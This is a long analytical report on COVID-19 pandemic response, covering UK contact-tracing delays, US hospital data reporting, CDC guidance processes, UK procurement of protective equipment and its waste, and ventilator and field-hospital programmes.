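
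These numbers are very large for a short delay, implying 8 to 12 additional cases within about a month for every delayed case. Yet a report that SAGE endorsed on 21 September, days before the error, had concluded that the whole tracing system was having only a marginal impact on transmission.

*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) used individual records instead of areas. It compared 15,285 of the late cases with 43,742 others from the same days, and followed both the contacts each case had named and the contacts those people named in turn. Tracing took six days for the late cases and three for the others. Among the contacts' own contacts outside households, 7.9% caught the virus if the original case was late, compared with 5.9% if it was not. There was no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths, although deaths were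 too rare for the study to rule out a small effect.

By a rough calculation from their figures, the higher infection rates outside households amount to fewer than 100 extra infections among recorded contacts. Even if each had led to ten more by November, the total would be about 1,000, less than 1% of Fetzer and Graeber's lowest estimate.

Both studies have weaknesses. Findlater and colleagues could not count infections among contacts whom nobody named. The backlog may also have slowed tracing for their comparison group, which would hide some of the harm. Most of the team worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which had replaced PHE, so they were partly assessing their own organization. As for the other study, Findlater and colleagues point out that infections were already rising faster in some regions when the error happened. Universities were also reopening that month, and an outbreak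 among students could raise both a city's number of delayed cases and its later infections.

The study of individual records is more convincing about the direct harm, because it tracked the people the error affected. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of British research, judged the evidence on contact tracing inconclusive. Twelve modelling studies had found a modest benefit if people cooperated, but the one natural experiment in the review had found none. England certainly lost three days of tracing to the error. Whether many people died as a result depends on how much the tracing would have helped, and it may not have helped much, because England's tracers were slow even in normal weeks.

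### The switch in American hospital data

American officials also needed to know how full the hospitals were. A 2006 law had required HHS to build a national network for sharing public health data in emergencies, but GAO found in 2017 that HHS had made little progress. In late March 2020 the White House asked hospitals to send their figures to the National Healthcare Safety Network, a CDC system that mainly tracks infections people catch in hospital. On 10 April HHS launched a second system, HHS Protect, which combined data from many sources. Hospitals could now report in five ways, including through the CDC or a private company, TeleTracking.

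That summer the White House gave the CDC four days to add a question asking each hospital how much remdesivir, a scarce antiviral drug, it had. The CDC replied that it needed longer to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, according to GAO's *COVID-19 HHS’s Collection of Hospital Capacity Data* (2021). This law generally requires federal agencies to take steps such as seeking public comment before collecting information from more than ten people. HHS also complained that the CDC's hospital data were incomplete.

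On 10 July, HHS told hospitals to stop using the CDC system, according to a letter from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2020). Hospitals had until 15 July to switch to TeleTracking or report through their state. HHS later admitted to Talking Points Memo that hospitals had not had much time to prepare, but said it had urgently needed the data to allocate that week's remdesivir (*HHS’ Last-Minute Order To Hospitals On COVID Data Created Weeks Of Chaos*).

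The switch immediately made the data worse. Two weeks later, HHS had still not begun its promised daily updates, and the founder of one tracking website complained that the figures were missing while hospital admissions were rising in 29 states (Michigan Public, 2020). Many hospitals had to build new data feeds or type in the figures by hand, and small ones often had nobody to do this at weekends. The definitions were also unclear. In one state, 80% of hospitals' questions were about what terms such as "intensive care bed" meant.

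Reporting improved after September, when the government made it a condition of payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. More than 80% of hospitals were reporting by November 2020, and by June 2021 at least 95% were reporting in every state except Alaska and Colorado. It's hard to attribute much of this improvement to the new system, since the threat of losing Medicare payments would probably have improved reporting to the CDC as well.

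The episode supports part of the authority view. An ordinary procedure did hold up the CDC, and HHS avoided the delay by moving the work elsewhere. But the move shortened only the decision lag. Thousands of hospitals still had to change their own systems, and they could not do that in five days, even under an order from Washington.

Even the complete data were of limited use outside the federal government. GAO interviewed officials in three states, and all of them relied on their own systems. One state received bed figures automatically every ten minutes. Federal teams using HHS Protect had flagged about 2,600 shortages by June 2021, but only about 100 needed federal help. Officials in one state told GAO that its shortages were over by the time anyone called.

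### Two changes in CDC advice

Faster data alone would not have been enough, because somebody also had to turn the evidence into advice. The CDC issued thousands of guidance documents during the pandemic. Typically, one of its task forces drafted a document, others reviewed it, and then the response leaders approved it. There were nine task forces by March 2021, and other government agencies also reviewed some major documents.

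The CDC did not recommend masks for healthy members of the public until 3 April 2020, when it recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people could not keep their distance. By 19 February, tests on the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship had found that about half of the infected people had no symptoms when tested. On 13 March, health officials tested the residents of a nursing home in Washington State and found no symptoms in 13 of the 23 people who tested positive. The CDC published that result on 27 March, a week before it changed its advice.

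The nursing home result took two weeks to publish, and the advice changed a week after that, more than six weeks after the evidence from the ship. Slow clearance cannot explain all of this delay. A positive test in someone without symptoms does not prove that the person can infect others, and officials also feared that the public would buy up masks that hospitals needed.

The advice on quarantine took much longer to change. The CDC had told people to stay at home for 14 days after contact with an infected person. In March 2020 Stephen Lauer and colleagues estimated that 97.5% of people who develop symptoms do so within 11.5 days of infection. But the CDC did not accept a shorter quarantine until 2 December, when it allowed ten days without a test or seven with a negative one. It estimated that the remaining risk of infecting others was about 1% after ten days and 5% after seven days with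 a negative test.

France had cut its quarantine to seven days in September, before the CDC acted, and the UK went from 14 days to ten in mid-December, after it. The CDC had less reason to hurry than with masks, because shortening quarantine lets some infected people out early. The change makes sense only if more people obey a shorter rule, or if the benefit to people in quarantine is worth the extra infections. The seven-day option also required plenty of tests, which the US did not have in the spring.

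In March 2021 Anne Schuchat, the CDC's second-in-command, reviewed the agency's main guidance for its new director. She found that the CDC had not consistently published the evidence behind major advice (*Summary of Guidance Review*, 2021). The CDC published a scientific brief on the same day it changed its quarantine advice. But the brief she lists for cloth masks is dated 20 November 2020, more than seven months after the mask advice, although the CDC had cited some studies in April. She also had trouble telling whether new versions of documents contained major or trivial changes.

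Some of the delay came from the number of documents. Many of them stated the length of quarantine, so changing it meant correcting each one. Schuchat recommended having the documents link to a single definition instead, and leaving outside organizations to adapt the advice for their own members.

Her review also contains a warning about skipping clearance. People outside the CDC had written or finalized three of the documents on its website. One of these, from 24 August 2020, said that people without symptoms did not necessarily need a test after exposure to the virus. The CDC replaced it 25 days later. Another, which argued for reopening schools, stayed up for three months.

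### The CDC's review of its own speed

In April 2022 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, ordered a wider review. It drew on about 170 interviews with staff and outsiders, and the CDC admitted in its summary to "some large, public mistakes". The agency concluded that its academic approach had sometimes slowed critical action. Hiring, performance reviews and promotion depended too heavily on publishing papers, so staff had little incentive to release a useful finding before it was ready for a journal. A briefing document quoted by Good Morning America called for "data for action" instead of "data for publication".

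The review describes several other causes of delay:

- Too many people and layers were involved in approving a document, and some of their comments concerned wording rather than substance.
- Staff often joined the emergency response for only 30 to 60 days, so priorities kept changing and people ended up in jobs that did not suit their skills.
- Guidance was long and full of caveats, which hid the main message.

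It recommended setting deadlines, using fewer internal reviewers, and releasing findings before formal publication with a plain statement of how certain they were. It also asked for new legal powers, including mandatory data reporting, an exemption from the Paperwork Reduction Act, and the flexible contracts that Operation Warp Speed had used.

The admissions are credible because they embarrass the agency that made them. But interviews are not enough to measure how many days each layer of review added, and the summary gives no such figures. The CDC could have recorded, for a sample of documents, when each draft entered and left each stage. Without that, we don't know whether cutting reviewers would save days or weeks. The agency also stood to gain from its requests for new powers, which put some of the blame on Congress.

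The CDC could act quickly when it chose to. On 30 July 2021 it published a report on an outbreak of the Delta variant in Massachusetts that it said officials had detected only a week earlier.

### Which reforms lasted

American hospitals went back to reporting through the CDC's system in December 2022. The requirement to report lapsed in spring 2024, but a permanent rule restored it that November. Hospitals must now report weekly on COVID-19, flu and RSV, and the health secretary can ask for daily figures in a declared emergency. This removes much of the reason for the rushed switch away from the CDC's system in July 2020.

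Laboratory reporting is weaker. The CARES Act required laboratories to report every COVID-19 test result, but that duty ended with the federal emergency in May 2023, and the CDC went back to depending mainly on state laws and voluntary agreements. The CDC had also promised to publish faster, but in January 2025 the new administration paused communications from health agencies, and the CDC's weekly scientific report missed an issue for the first time in more than 60 years.

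In Europe, a law of November 2022 strengthened the mandate of the EU's disease control agency and required a digital platform for surveillance. In the UK, the Inquiry's first report recommended better systems for collecting and sharing data in an emergency, and testing them in pandemic exercises. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), last updated on 27 November 2026, tracks the government's progress on the Inquiry's recommendations. A public tracker makes a recommendation harder to forget, but only an exercise with realistic numbers of cases would reveal another flaw like the row limit.

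## Buying protective equipment in an emergency

British officials buying masks and gowns in spring 2020 had billions of pounds, permission to skip competitive tenders, and a prime minister who wanted them to do whatever it took. But they lacked a full stockpile, suppliers who could deliver, and a reliable record of how much equipment hospitals were using. Their experience is a test of how far money and emergency powers can replace preparation.

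### A stockpile for a different disease

The UK set up its stockpile of PPE after the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Officials planned for it to last 15 weeks, the expected length of one wave of flu, and meant it only for hospital staff treating patients with symptoms. They expected care homes, GPs and pharmacies to buy their own. But people without symptoms also spread COVID-19, so staff needed protection in far more places.

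Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026) found that much of the stockpile was also missing or out of date. In January 2020 England held 3.8 million FFP3 respirators, tight-fitting masks that filter out 99% of particles, but officials expected only 1.3 million to be usable by April. A few months earlier, England had less than a quarter of its target for aprons and gloves. England, Scotland and Wales had no gowns. In June 2019 expert advisers had recommended buying 20 million, but the responsible board did not discuss the idea until October, and buying began only in February 2020.

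The government planned to refill the stockpile through "just-in-time" contracts, under which suppliers promised to deliver quickly in an emergency. The contracts cost less than storing more equipment, and officials checked every six months that the suppliers could deliver. Supply Chain Coordination Ltd, the state-owned company that buys for the health service in England, activated the contracts on 31 January. The suppliers failed to deliver what they had promised, and nobody had told the company to prepare a backup plan.

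The contracts were with several suppliers, which offered protection if one firm failed. But the suppliers all depended on the same factories and freight routes, so a single problem could disrupt all of them at once. By 19 March, the Cabinet Office had calculated that England would run out of aprons and some types of mask in less than two weeks.

### Why prices rose everywhere at once

Before the pandemic, China made 40% to 60% of the world's masks, aprons, coveralls and eye protection, and Malaysia and Thailand made 85% of the world's medical gloves. In early 2020 China kept more of its own output and bought equipment from abroad. Other producers restricted exports too. Chinese export prices rose by between 32% and 1,252%, depending on the item.

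Prices rose so far because neither buyers nor factories could adjust quickly. If demand grows by a factor *m*, the price rises by a factor of roughly

*m*^(1/(*d* + *s*)),

where *d* is the percentage by which buyers cut their orders for each 1% rise in price, and *s* is the percentage by which factories raise output. Hospitals cannot do without masks, so *d* is small, and new production lines take months, so *s* is small at first. If *d* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.3, a doubling of demand quadruples the price. Once factories have had time to expand and *s* has reached 2, the same doubling raises the price by only about 40%.

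Shortages also made buyers order more than they were using. Suppose a hospital uses 1,000 gowns a week and keeps two weeks' supply. If its use rises to 1,500, it orders 2,500 that week: 1,500 to replace the gowns it used and 1,000 to bring its stock up to 3,000. A distributor that follows the same rule then orders 5,500 from the factory, so a 50% rise in use becomes a 450% rise in factory orders. Supply chain experts call this the bullwhip effect.

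Rationing makes shortages worse, because a hospital that expects to receive half its order has a reason to ask for twice as much. Supply Chain Coordination Ltd began rationing at the end of January. Demand for its hand gel rose by about 4,500%, and its staff believed hospitals were ordering more than they needed. Two British government teams also sometimes bid against each other for the same goods, one buying directly from Chinese manufacturers and distributors and the other from middlemen.

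In one contract, dated 29 April 2020, the health department agreed to pay an investment firm, Ayanda Capital, £252.5 million for 50 million FFP2 respirators, which filter slightly less than FFP3s, and 150 million surgical masks. The average price was £1.26 each, whereas an ordinary surgical mask had cost pennies before the pandemic. The National Audit Office later calculated that the government spent £12.5 billion on PPE between February and July 2020, and that the same items would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices.

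### Buying from strangers

The UK was quick to start buying. On 10 March the head of NHS England asked a colleague, Emily Lawson, to find out why hospitals' orders were not arriving. The health department then set up an emergency buying unit, the PPE Cell, and agreed its first pandemic contract for PPE on 22 March.

Delivery was much harder. The existing system served 226 hospital trusts in England, and the new one had to reach about 58,000 places, including care homes and GP surgeries. The stockpile was in a single warehouse, and getting goods out was so hard that Lawson compared it to a deep-freeze. Army logisticians joined the effort on 20 March, and a private company opened a larger warehouse a few days later. This helped, but until May the PPE Cell could not track when its purchases would arrive.

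Officials also had trouble finding good suppliers. On 23 March the Cabinet Office warned against a public appeal for PPE unless there was a proper system for sorting the replies. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, made the appeal anyway on 10 April. The government received about 25,000 offers from 15,000 suppliers in roughly 15 weeks. On one day in May, officials were assessing 6,063 offers, negotiating 371 and awarding contracts for only three.

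Each offer to the PPE Cell had to pass through eight teams in turn, so even good offers took weeks. Vaccine developers had saved months by running steps at the same time. One manager wrote in April that officials had "designed the least efficient process possible". The process did let a large group of beginners start work quickly, since each team had to learn only one step. In July the unit reorganized into teams that each handled one type of equipment from start to finish, but the worst of the shortage was over by then.

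Emergency exemptions from safety rules saved less time than they seemed to. At first, they cut the average approval time for masks from about 12 weeks to two. But British officials had to inspect more equipment after it arrived, and by 9 April about 4.5 million items were waiting for clearance. Britain also had too few accredited testing laboratories, and in July surgical gowns had to wait between three months and a year.

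The other three nations bought most of their own equipment, which allows a rough comparison. The per-person figures here are calculated from Hallett's spending and population totals.

| | Stocks in spring 2020 | PPE spending | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Under two weeks of aprons and some masks | £13.8 billion | About £240 |
| Scotland | Under one day of long-sleeved gowns and FFP3 respirators | £446 million | About £80 |
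| Wales | About ten days of gloves, six weeks of aprons | £385 million | About £130 |
| Northern Ireland | Three weeks of gloves, one week of aprons, no eye protection | £419 million | About £230 |

All four UK nations ran short of protective equipment, but England spent about three times as much per person as Scotland. The Scottish and Welsh buying agencies already provided almost all of their hospitals' equipment and dealt directly with suppliers. In England, Supply Chain Coordination Ltd supplied only about half of trusts and had no direct relationships with suppliers, because it subcontracted the buying for each of its 11 categories of goods to separate companies. This supports the preparation view, although the smaller countries also had an easier job, and England shared some of its equipment with them.

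### The High Priority Lane

While thousands of offers waited, people with contacts in government approached ministers and senior officials directly and kept asking for updates. In late March, officials set up a separate mailbox and team for these offers, first called the VIP Lane and later the High Priority Lane. They wanted to stop the calls from disrupting everyone else, and they believed that offers from well-known people would be better than average.

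| | High Priority Lane | Other offers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that made offers | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers that won contracts | 54 (13%) | 160 (1%) |
| Contracts awarded directly to manufacturers | 11% | 28% |

Offers in the lane went through the same final checks as others but reached them sooner. Officials contacted the suppliers within about a day and helped them complete their paperwork. Speed mattered because prices changed so fast that officials generally stopped treating an offer as credible after two weeks. A supplier at the back of the ordinary queue could therefore lose its chance before anyone read its offer.

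The higher success rate does not by itself prove favouritism, because the offers might have been better. But better offers should have led to better contracts, and the health department eventually confirmed quality problems in 21 of the lane's 117 contracts (18%), compared with 19 of the other 257 (7%). Average prices were also higher in the lane. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the lane closed in May and its contracts came from the most desperate weeks. Even so, there is little sign that suppliers who knew a minister were safer than those who did not. Nearly two-thirds of the people who referred suppliers had not checked them.

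Ayanda's offer shows how a connection could escape scrutiny. One of its advisers had sat on the Board of Trade, a government advisory body, and a trade official vouched for him. The company truthfully declared no conflict of interest, because the form asked only about links to the health department and its agencies.

Hallett found that the lane favoured some suppliers, but found no evidence of corruption or cronyism by ministers or officials in the final contract decisions. Of the 36 people whose referrals led to contracts, 15 had a connection to the governing Conservative Party and none represented another party. Officials rejected all of the roughly 20 suppliers that Labour's Rachel Reeves referred. Hallett attributes the bias to the lane being known mainly to ministers, their advisers and senior officials. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the lane broke the legal duty to treat offers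 equally, although it thought the two suppliers in that case would very likely have won their contracts anyway.

Anti-corruption groups and lawyers for bereaved families are harsher. Transparency International UK reported in 2024 that 135 pandemic contracts, worth £15.3 billion, each had at least three warning signs of corruption. Some of those signs, such as a lack of competition, were normal in 2020 and prove little. But the government published 94% of its early notices of PPE contracts after the 30-day legal deadline, so journalists and rival bidders could not question the deals in time to change course.

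### Where the £10 billion went

The UK spent about £14.9 billion on PPE and wasted almost £10 billion of it. The health department's accounts for 2020–21 give the clearest breakdown, but their total is smaller because they cover only one year and one department.

| Reason for the loss in value | Amount |
|---|---|
| The market price fell below what the department had paid | £4.7 billion |
| The item was unsuitable for the health service, but others might use it | £2.6 billion |
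| The department had more than it could use before the expiry date | £0.75 billion |
| The item was unusable | £0.67 billion |

The accounts record a fall in value only for equipment that was still in storage at the end of the year, so this table excludes an overpriced gown that a nurse wore in April 2020. The largest loss, £4.7 billion, is therefore mostly the cost of buying more than hospitals needed while prices were at their highest.

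Unsuitable goods were a smaller problem by quantity. The department judged 3.86 billion items unfit to pass on, about a tenth of the 38 billion that it and Supply Chain Coordination Ltd had ordered by June 2020. Some of these items matched the order but did not meet the health service's needs. The health service did not use Ayanda's 50 million respirators because they had ear loops instead of head straps and might not have fitted tightly. Ayanda said they matched the specification it had received.

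The department estimates that it lost £256 million to PPE fraud, about 3% of the £8.6 billion it committed in those months. The true loss could be higher, because its anti-fraud unit had only ten staff and no effective strategy until June 2020. By December 2024 the department had recovered about £63 million. In December 2025 the government's Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner, Tom Hayhoe, supported dropping £762 million of claims against suppliers because they were unlikely to succeed, though some of the claims may involve fraud.

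Prosecutors in England and Wales know of only one criminal investigation into PPE purchases, which concerns the supplier PPE Medpro. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) says that Hallett is withholding a chapter on the company to protect that investigation. Even if fraud were several times the official estimate, it would account for only a small part of the waste.

### The American airlift and the EU's joint orders

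The US had similar trouble. Its Strategic National Stockpile had given out about 85 million N95 respirators, the American equivalent of FFP2s, during the swine flu pandemic and had never replaced most of them. In early March 2020 it held about 12 million usable ones, while the health department thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year. States were soon bidding against one another and against the federal government.

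On 29 March the government began Project Air Bridge, under which it paid to fly equipment from Asia for private distributors. Flying took a day or two, compared with about a month by sea. In return, the distributors had to sell about half of each load in places the government chose. The *Washington Post* reported in May that the flights had brought in only 768,000 N95 respirators, compared with 85 million from other federal purchases. An airlift can deliver existing goods sooner, but it doesn't increase production.

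The EU had a 2014 legal agreement that let countries buy medical supplies jointly. The Commission used it on 28 February to seek gloves and gowns for a group of member states, but received no suitable offers. A second attempt on 17 March, which included masks and goggles, drew enough offers to meet the countries' requests. Each country then had to place its own orders. Meanwhile, France requisitioned masks and Germany banned most exports of protective equipment, even to other EU members. The UK could have joined the scheme but did not, which ministers blamed on missed emails.

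The Commission had quality problems too. In May it stopped distributing an order of 10 million masks after Poland and the Netherlands complained about the first batches. The EU had arranged in advance how its members would buy together, but it had not secured any suppliers. This suggests that a purchasing agreement is weak preparation unless factories have already promised part of their output.

### Could the buyers have waited?

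British officials argue that they had to pay the going price at once or lose the goods to another country. This is convincing for March and April. Hospitals had days or weeks of stock left, and British officials in China lost deals while they waited for approval from London.

The argument also justifies buying some equipment that nobody ends up using. If each missing item does harm *h* and each surplus item costs *c*, a buyer should order enough that the chance of meeting demand is

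*h*/(*h* + *c*).

If being one gown short is 19 times as bad as having one left over, the buyer should order enough to be 95% sure of meeting demand. The size of that order depends on how well the buyer can predict demand. Suppose the best forecast is 100 million gowns, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is 50 million, the buyer needs about 182 million gowns. If it is 10 million, about 116 million are enough. Better records that reduced the error by this much would cut the planned surplus from 82 million to 16 million without making a shortage more likely.

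The PPE Cell had very poor records. Most hospitals did not track how much equipment they used, so the Cell's modellers had to estimate usage and deliberately aimed high. The Cell did not have enough data to set proper buying targets until May. By June its modelling showed that it was going to buy far too much, yet it kept looking for new suppliers until the end of the month. Purchases made after that modelling are much harder to defend.

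Buying equipment quickly also did not guarantee that staff got it quickly. By December 2020, only 42% of the 30 billion items the government held or had on order had passed quality checks. The government had paid emergency prices for many items that it could not deliver in time.

The Treasury tried to limit prices by requiring officials to make reasonable attempts to pay no more than 25% above the recent average. But officials calculated that average from the previous two weeks' purchases, so the limit rose with the market. If officials had paid the limit on every purchase, prices could have risen 2.4-fold in eight weeks (1.25^4) without breaking the rule.

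Officials sometimes had more time than they thought. When Downing Street told them to close deals for lateral flow tests within a day, they kept negotiating over a weekend and saved hundreds of millions of pounds. The market for tests was different from the market for protective equipment, but the case shows that a seller's deadline is not always real.

New factories added to the supply of protective equipment instead of taking it from another country. A British manufacturing programme delivered its first aprons 25 days after its team formed. By December 2020, domestic factories could meet about 70% of expected demand for PPE other than gloves, up from 30% in July. Hallett thinks the programme could have started up to six weeks earlier, because officials had drafted plans in March. British gowns and eye protection cost more than Chinese ones, but only 29% of the British contracts had performance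 problems, compared with 56% of those placed by the team buying from China.

A larger stockpile would have given officials time to wait for prices to fall and factories to expand. Hallett recommends at least three months' supply for the whole health and care system. The National Audit Office estimated that the PPE the government bought over six months in 2020 would have cost £2.5 billion at normal prices, so three months' worth would cost roughly £1.25 billion. Most PPE lasts about five years, so replacing it would cost about £250 million a year plus storage, or less if hospitals use the older items before they expire. The £10 billion the UK wasted would have paid for about 40 years of these replacements, excluding storage. In September 2025 the stockpiles in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were still below target, and new gloves were taking a year to arrive.

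## Ventilators and field hospitals built fast and little used

Governments rushed to buy ventilators and build emergency hospitals in spring 2020. They got thousands of machines and beds within weeks or months, but in the UK and the US most were never used. Either officials badly misjudged what they needed, or they sensibly prepared for a disaster that didn't happen.

### A worst case of 90,000 ventilators

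A mechanical ventilator takes over a patient's breathing. At the beginning of March 2020, NHS England calculated that it could need up to 90,000 beds with ventilators, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020). This figure came from a "reasonable worst-case" scenario, a planning assumption rather than a prediction of the most likely outcome. English hospitals had at most about 7,400 ventilators, including some from ambulances and children's departments.

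The estimate of how many ventilators were needed fell from 59,000 on 12 February to 17,500 on 24 March and 6,200 by 8 April, according to figures from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in Wired-Gov's *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response*. The health department began looking for more ventilators on 3 March, and ministers agreed on a much larger effort on 12 March, a month after the first estimate.

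On 16 March the prime minister called on about 60 manufacturers to join what became the Ventilator Challenge. The business department also appealed to the public, which brought in about 5,300 offers by early May. Hallett found that only 40 of the first 700 were worth following up, and the government's chief commercial officer said that sorting the offers "nearly broke the back of the team". Approaching selected companies worked better. Penlon, a small British supplier, teamed up with Ford, Airbus and other large manufacturers, and their consortium had a production contract by 26 March.

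### New designs and existing ones

The Cabinet Office paid to expand production of existing ventilators and to develop new ones. Ramani Moonesinghe, NHS England's clinical director for critical care, wrote the first specification with her husband, an engineer, in one working day. It described a very basic machine, because officials expected to need huge numbers almost at once. As doctors learned more about COVID-19, the medicines regulator revised the specification three times, adding more advanced features such as assisted breathing. Designers therefore had to keep changing machines they had just begun.

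All four ventilator designs the Cabinet Office bought were existing products or modifications of them. The department believed that five new designs could have met the regulator's standards with more time. This supports the preparation view, since car and aircraft factories could increase production of a working machine much faster than engineers could invent one.

The programme also followed the loss view. The Cabinet Office covered the reasonable costs of every company still in the competition, not just the eventual winners, and so spent £113 million on designs, components and factory capacity for ventilators it never bought.

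| Source | In place by mid-April 2020 | In place by 30 June | Total bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from the private sector | 1,200 | None (returned) | – | – |
| Bought by the health department, mostly abroad | 400 | 2,600 | 11,100 | £292 million, including other oxygen equipment |
| Made through the Ventilator Challenge | 200 | 12,300 | 15,200 | £277 million, including abandoned designs |

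Only about 600 new machines had arrived by the April peak, half as many as the NHS had borrowed. On about 14 April, COVID-19 patients occupied 2,849 ventilator beds in England, other patients occupied 1,031, and 2,938 were free. Officials knew of nobody who had needed a ventilator and gone without. By 16 September, the two programmes had sent hospitals about 2,150, or 8%, of their new machines.

The two programmes cost £569 million before VAT. Hallett puts total British spending on ventilators at about £700 million, and VAT may account for most of the difference.

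The health department's purchases were ahead in mid-April, but by the end of June British factories had delivered almost five times as many machines. The factories' ventilators cost less on average, about £18,300 each including the cost of failed designs, compared with £22,300 for those the department bought. But the department bought more of the expensive intensive care models, so the averages are not directly comparable.

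Some of the imports were unsuitable. The first model the department bought was the Shangri-La 510S, a Chinese ventilator designed mainly for moving patients. A consultant in the West Midlands warned that using it in intensive care could lead to "significant patient harm, including death". Officials withdrew it on 19 April, and the loss after a partial refund was about £1.2 million. Scotland accepted only a few ventilators, from brands its staff already knew.

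### The General Motors and Philips contracts

The American stockpile had about 16,660 ventilators ready in March 2020, and President Trump promised 100,000 more within 100 days. The government signed contracts worth nearly $3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full* (2020).

General Motors had never made ventilators, so it worked with a small manufacturer, Ventec. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, GM agreed to supply 30,000 machines for $489.4 million, about $16,300 each, with 6,132 due by 1 June. When the government announced the deal, New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) pointed out that most of the machines were due well after the expected peak. GM delivered all 30,000 by the end of August.

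Years before the pandemic, federal planners paid Philips to develop a cheap ventilator for this kind of emergency. In 2019 they ordered 10,000 at about $3,280 each, for delivery by 2022. When the pandemic began, the government instead ordered 43,000 of a more complicated hospital model at about $15,000 each. Congressional investigators concluded that it would have overpaid by as much as $500 million, according to ProPublica's *The Trump Administration Is Backing Out of a $647 Million Ventilator Deal*. Philips had delivered 12,300 when the government cancelled the remaining 30,700 (Philips, 2020).

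By then doctors were using ventilators less, and the stockpile held nearly 120,000. At one point that summer, the health department had handed out 15,057 and still had 95,713 in storage, 24x7 Magazine reported. The government also spent $200 million sending thousands of ventilators abroad, according to *US spent $200M to send thousands of ventilators to other countries* in Becker's Hospital Review.

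Stored ventilators need maintenance to stay usable. A contractor services every machine in the federal stockpile once a year, according to ASPR's *SNS held Ventilator Maintenance*. New York State spent $452.8 million on ventilators and other durable equipment and used three of the new items during the pandemic, but it had no clear plan for maintaining the rest, according to a state audit described by Iversen (2025) in *Audit finds New York’s $453 million medical equipment stockpile mostly unused*.

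### Field hospitals in Wuhan, New York and England

China built the first emergency hospitals of the pandemic. Workers put up Huoshenshan, a 1,000-bed hospital in Wuhan, in about ten days. The city also turned stadiums and exhibition halls into 16 "Fangcang" shelter hospitals for people with mild or moderate illness. Simiao Chen and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that the shelters had about 13,000 beds and cared for about 12,000 patients.

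The US Army Corps of Engineers converted convention centres and other buildings into field hospitals. NPR calculated in May 2020 that these projects had cost more than $660 million, and found that most of the sites had treated no patients. The Javits Center in New York, the busiest site, was at first meant for people without COVID-19 but started admitting those with it in early April.

England opened seven Nightingale hospitals, mostly in conference centres. Ministers approved the first, in London, on 23 March, and it opened 11 days later. Together, the hospitals cost £358 million, according to *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2024).

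| Site | Days to open | Beds | Patients | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huoshenshan, Wuhan | About 10 | 1,000 | About 3,000 | – |
| Wuhan's shelter hospitals | About 2 for the first ones | About 13,000 | About 12,000 | – |
| Javits Center, New York | About 7 | About 2,500 planned | About 1,100 | – |
| London Nightingale | 11 | 500 at first, 4,000 planned | 57 | £132 million |
| Birmingham Nightingale | 20 from announcement | Up to 4,000 possible | None | £50 million |

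Only three of the Nightingales admitted COVID-19 patients. Manchester admitted 84. Exeter admitted 247 by Dunton's figures, although an NHS England statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry gives 125 by March 2021. The programme therefore cost between about £0.9 million and £1.3 million per COVID-19 patient. This figure overstates the waste, because several sites also provided vaccinations, scans or outpatient clinics.

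The London Nightingale opened almost as quickly as Wuhan's Huoshenshan hospital, but Wuhan's new hospitals were much busier because the city's existing ones were already overflowing. Wuhan's shelter hospitals also isolated people who might otherwise have infected their families, so they were useful even for patients who needed little treatment. The Nightingale was meant only for unconscious patients on ventilators, and only if ordinary hospitals ran out of room.

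### Beds without nurses

China could also send more than 40,000 health workers to Wuhan and the surrounding province, because the rest of the country had far fewer cases. In England, by contrast, all regions came under pressure within a few weeks of each other. "An ICU bed is not a piece of furniture," Kevin Fong, a doctor who advised NHS England, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Each bed needs a team of specialists around it.

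The limit was severe in London, which normally had about 800 critical care beds. A ventilated patient normally has one specialist nurse, but at the end of March health leaders allowed each nurse to cover up to four patients, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*. If London had just enough specialist nurses for its usual beds, they could then cover at most 3,200 patients (800 × 4).

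London's hospitals already planned to expand to 3,642 beds without the Nightingale field hospital. Adding its 4,000 beds would have left nearly ten patients for each of the 800 specialist nurses if every bed were full. NHS England hoped to bring in staff from other regions and have less specialized nurses help, but by December it advised no more than two ventilated patients per specialist nurse.

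The staff shortage limited admissions even when the London Nightingale had few patients. The *Guardian* reported in April 2020 that the hospital had been unable to take about 50 patients, 30 of them because it lacked staff. Amanda Pritchard, then NHS England's chief executive, acknowledged in her statement that the hospital's need for staff caused tensions with the hospitals that had lent them.

The supply of kidney machines was a limit, as well as staffing. By early April, about 24% of ventilated patients also needed a machine to do the work of their kidneys. NHS England expected up to 1,200 patients to need this treatment at the peak and had 950 suitable machines. Several Nightingales could not treat these patients because their designers had expected COVID-19 to damage only the lungs.

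### The case for insurance

People don't regret insuring their home because it failed to burn down. By the same reasoning, a government should judge spare capacity by what it could have known when it paid. Spare capacity that costs *C* is worth buying if

*C* < *p* × *s* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance of needing it, *L* is the loss it would prevent if all of it worked, and *s* is the share that would have the staff and supplies to work.

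Take the £569 million that the UK spent on its two ventilator programmes, and suppose that:

- a bad second wave would bring 10,000 more patients than the old ventilators could support;
- half of them would survive on a ventilator, and all would die without one;
- preventing a death is worth £1 million, roughly half the value that British officials use for road safety.

The new ventilators would then save 5,000 lives, worth £5 billion. With staff for all of them, they would be worth buying if the chance of such a wave was above 11% (£0.569 billion ÷ £5 billion). With staff for only a quarter, the chance would have to be above 46%. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions and leave out storage costs and the value of the machines in later emergencies.

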